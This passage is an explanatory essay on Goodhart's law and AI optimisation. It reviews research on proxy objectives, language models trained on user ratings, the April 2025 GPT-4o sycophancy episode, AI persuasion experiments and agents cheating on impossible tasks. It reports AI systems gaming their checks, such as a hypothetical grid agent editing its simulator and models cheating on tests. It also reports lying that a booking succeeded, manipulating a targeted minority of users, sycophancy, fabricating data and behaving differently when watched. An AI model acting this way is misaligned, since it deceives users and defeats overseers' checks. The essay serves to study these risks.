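*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a March 2026 paper by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, gives a mathematical reason to expect gains at moderate capability and disaster at extreme capability. In their model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

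A result is defined as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a plan chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

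The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / q

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, one with a chance of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a chance slightly above the primordial value. D grows as the primordial value approaches zero, which roughly corresponds to safe outcomes becoming rarer. For each possible outcome, one calculates the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these averages is q.

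Dividing by q greatly increases the requirement, because the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be achievable. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to identify about a million of them for a good chance that at least one is achievable.

For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin has a 0.001 chance of heads, D is about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion choices. With less information, the agent's expected result is catastrophic because the agent is competent. Random behaviour in the same setting would be safe.

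The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy measures how many power cuts occur and whether the code passes regular simulations. Most cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change to the code accepted, so it could do little harm.

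A further theorem in the paper, "Goldilocks' Law", covers more tightly constrained agents, which are penalised for moving away from the best uninformed plans. The penalty matters less as optimisation pressure rises. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure will let the agent do better than the contemporary value, provided only that some of the starting plans may turn out to be better than others. Under light pressure the agent shifts its choices only slightly among plans that were harmless to begin with, so even a crude proxy can help. The theorem does not give the size of the gain or a safe level of pressure.

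The main theorem depends on the assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a slightly different blackout. A second version sorts outcomes into known groups and lets the agent generalise perfectly within each group. The paper argues that this hardly helps, but the argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is reachable, all of them are. If a group instead contained a million equally good outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was, and the multiplier 1/q would fall from a million to about 1.6.

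The estimate for coding agents also looks too high. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But by their own interpretation, D depends on the information needed to find any safe outcome, not to describe one exactly. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, each specification would need only about ten bits.

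The assumption of a fixed objective matters just as much. Companies often change the weights in their feeds, and an agent could receive corrections while it works or ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of continual learning. They also warn that although a designer can rule out any one failure after finding it, there may be too many possible failures to list in advance.

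### Looking for the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that if moderate optimisation pressure helps and extreme pressure is catastrophic, developers can't find out in advance where the change occurs. They can't turn everything they want into a formula, so their stated objective differs from their real one. Training adds further errors because data and computing power are limited and no model can represent every possible solution.

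Developers would need a mathematical description of the real goal to work out whether the tails of these errors are heavy enough to do harm, and they don't have one. The paper adds that systems such as recommenders change the behaviour they learn from, so the best solution can change while developers are looking for it.

This is a strong argument against deriving the breaking point from theory, but developers can look for it by experiment. People can often judge whether an answer is good without being able to write down a formula for goodness. Developers can therefore raise the optimisation pressure in steps, ask people to rate a sample of the results at each step, and stop when the ratings fall.

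That method works if performance declines gradually, people can recognise the decline, and the damage is reversible. It works badly for rare disasters. If one action in a million is catastrophic, a sample of 10,000 actions has a 1 per cent chance of including one. Also, an agent that could tell when people were checking its work might behave differently at other times.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. But no one can tell whether a particular limit is low enough without knowing where the breaking point is. A limit safe for every possible kind of error would rule out many systems that already work well. The argument therefore supports caution about large increases in optimisation pressure more clearly than it supports any particular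 limit.

The paper also calls severe Goodhart failure a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, arguing that errors can grow in many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. The theorems it cites cover particular families of distributions, and no one has shown that the harmful ones describe real AI systems.

### Why proxies might keep up

Sceptics can point out that a stronger optimiser need not use the same proxy as a weaker one. In the reward-model and medical experiments, the decline came later with better proxies, or had not appeared by the end of training. Developers of stronger systems will usually have larger models and more data to judge those systems with.

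Operators can also correct failures, as YouTube did when clickbait spread and as the researchers did in the arithmetic experiment. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because customers will not keep paying for an agent that passes its tests but produces broken software. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a hundredfold increase in optimisation pressure while holding everything else fixed is assuming that the company will ignore its own results.

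Stronger systems may also understand the goal better. A system that can write a complicated program can probably work out that the client didn't want a list of memorised answers. More capable coding models did better on hidden tests in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. If this continues, systems will become less likely to misunderstand their instructions as the harm they could do by misunderstanding them grows.

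These replies weaken the claim that disaster follows automatically from more optimisation, but each has limits. The benefit of extra data grows very slowly under Aouad and colleagues' formula, and extra data won't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as approving work too complicated for them to check. Correction requires someone to notice the failure in time. A system may understand what people want but still pursue something else if its training rewarded that instead.

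The extrapolation depends on whether optimisation pressure grows faster than the quality of the proxy. On the worked best-of-n curve, doubling d from 2 to 4 left the gain at 0.8, but the gain was falling at d = 4. If a better proxy halves the constant b to 0.05, the gain at d = 4 is 1.6 and still rising. If d then reaches 12, the gain falls to zero even with the better proxy. A forecast therefore needs estimates of how fast both optimisation pressure and proxy quality are changing, and results from feeds don't provide either estimate for AI agents.

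### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings resemble feeds more closely than most AI systems do. In both, the proxy is the user's immediate response, but a chatbot writes its own content. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could do, using small models that are now well out of date. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They note that recommenders also commonly learn from either repeated rounds of real use or simulated users.

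The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement. In another setting, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. Users gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it treated the others appropriately. This earned the highest total reward. Harm to so few users would hardly show in an average across all of them, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the model.

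Adding safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying but tried to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from exploitable ratings, but not how often real users give such ratings. It also does not support the idea that longer planning makes manipulation worse, since training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two. The researchers attributed this result to unstable training and expected better methods to change it, but they have not demonstrated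 this.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

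The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had used to train the model, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on any test that measures approval.

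The company responded quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let such problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

Both sides can use this episode. A modest change in the reward spoiled a widely used product in a way that did not show up in the company's metrics, as one would expect from the Goodhart thesis. But people noticed within days, and the company could undo the change. Users can spot sycophancy in a conversation fairly easily, but not a false report about a booking. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because no one understood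 all the ways it could go wrong.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Russell worried that recommenders might change people to suit the algorithm. A feed can influence people only through its choice of posts, but a chatbot can also make arguments. Experiments on AI persuasion measure an ability that a system could misuse if its proxy rewarded changing its users. They do not test Goodhart's law directly, because the system persuades people on the researchers' instructions.

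That ability is now considerable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments, with 19,145 people in total, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including world champion debaters. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, AI moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

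The advantage seems to come mainly from how fast AI can supply information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The same model can therefore have very different effects depending on how its operator limits it. The effect of AI also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

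These people had agreed, or were at least paid, to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks of normal use, randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

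| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation starters. But the lack of opportunities doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the treatment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation,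 compared with 212 in the open one.

Users were also more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade people might lose more of them, so the pursuit of profit could limit this kind of influence.

The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues are compatible with those of Velez and colleagues, because a system may be very persuasive when someone listens to it and still have little influence in ordinary use. An extrapolation from capability alone would have predicted much larger effects than Velez and colleagues found. But their result should not be treated as an upper limit either. They gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions, did not train it to persuade, and restricted it to one subject. A system trained on users' responses could learn which subjects and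 moments work best for each person. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and paid people to use the chatbot often.

### Agents that game their measures

Agents provide more direct evidence about proxies, because testers can give them tasks with no honest solution and see whether they cheat. Anthropic ran such tests for its April 2026 system card, the safety document it published with the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates of cheating for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

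| Test | Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in all four comparisons, and telling it not to cheat helped more than it had with Opus 4.6. This supports the view that developers can improve an agent's behaviour as its abilities grow. But the newer model still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems after the testers told it not to. These rates don't show how often it would cheat in normal work, where most tasks have an honest solution. The summary also reports that the model fabricated data and cited sources it had not consulted, but it reports no clear case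 of deception unrelated to the task.

A falling rate of cheating also reflects only the loopholes that testers thought to include. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.
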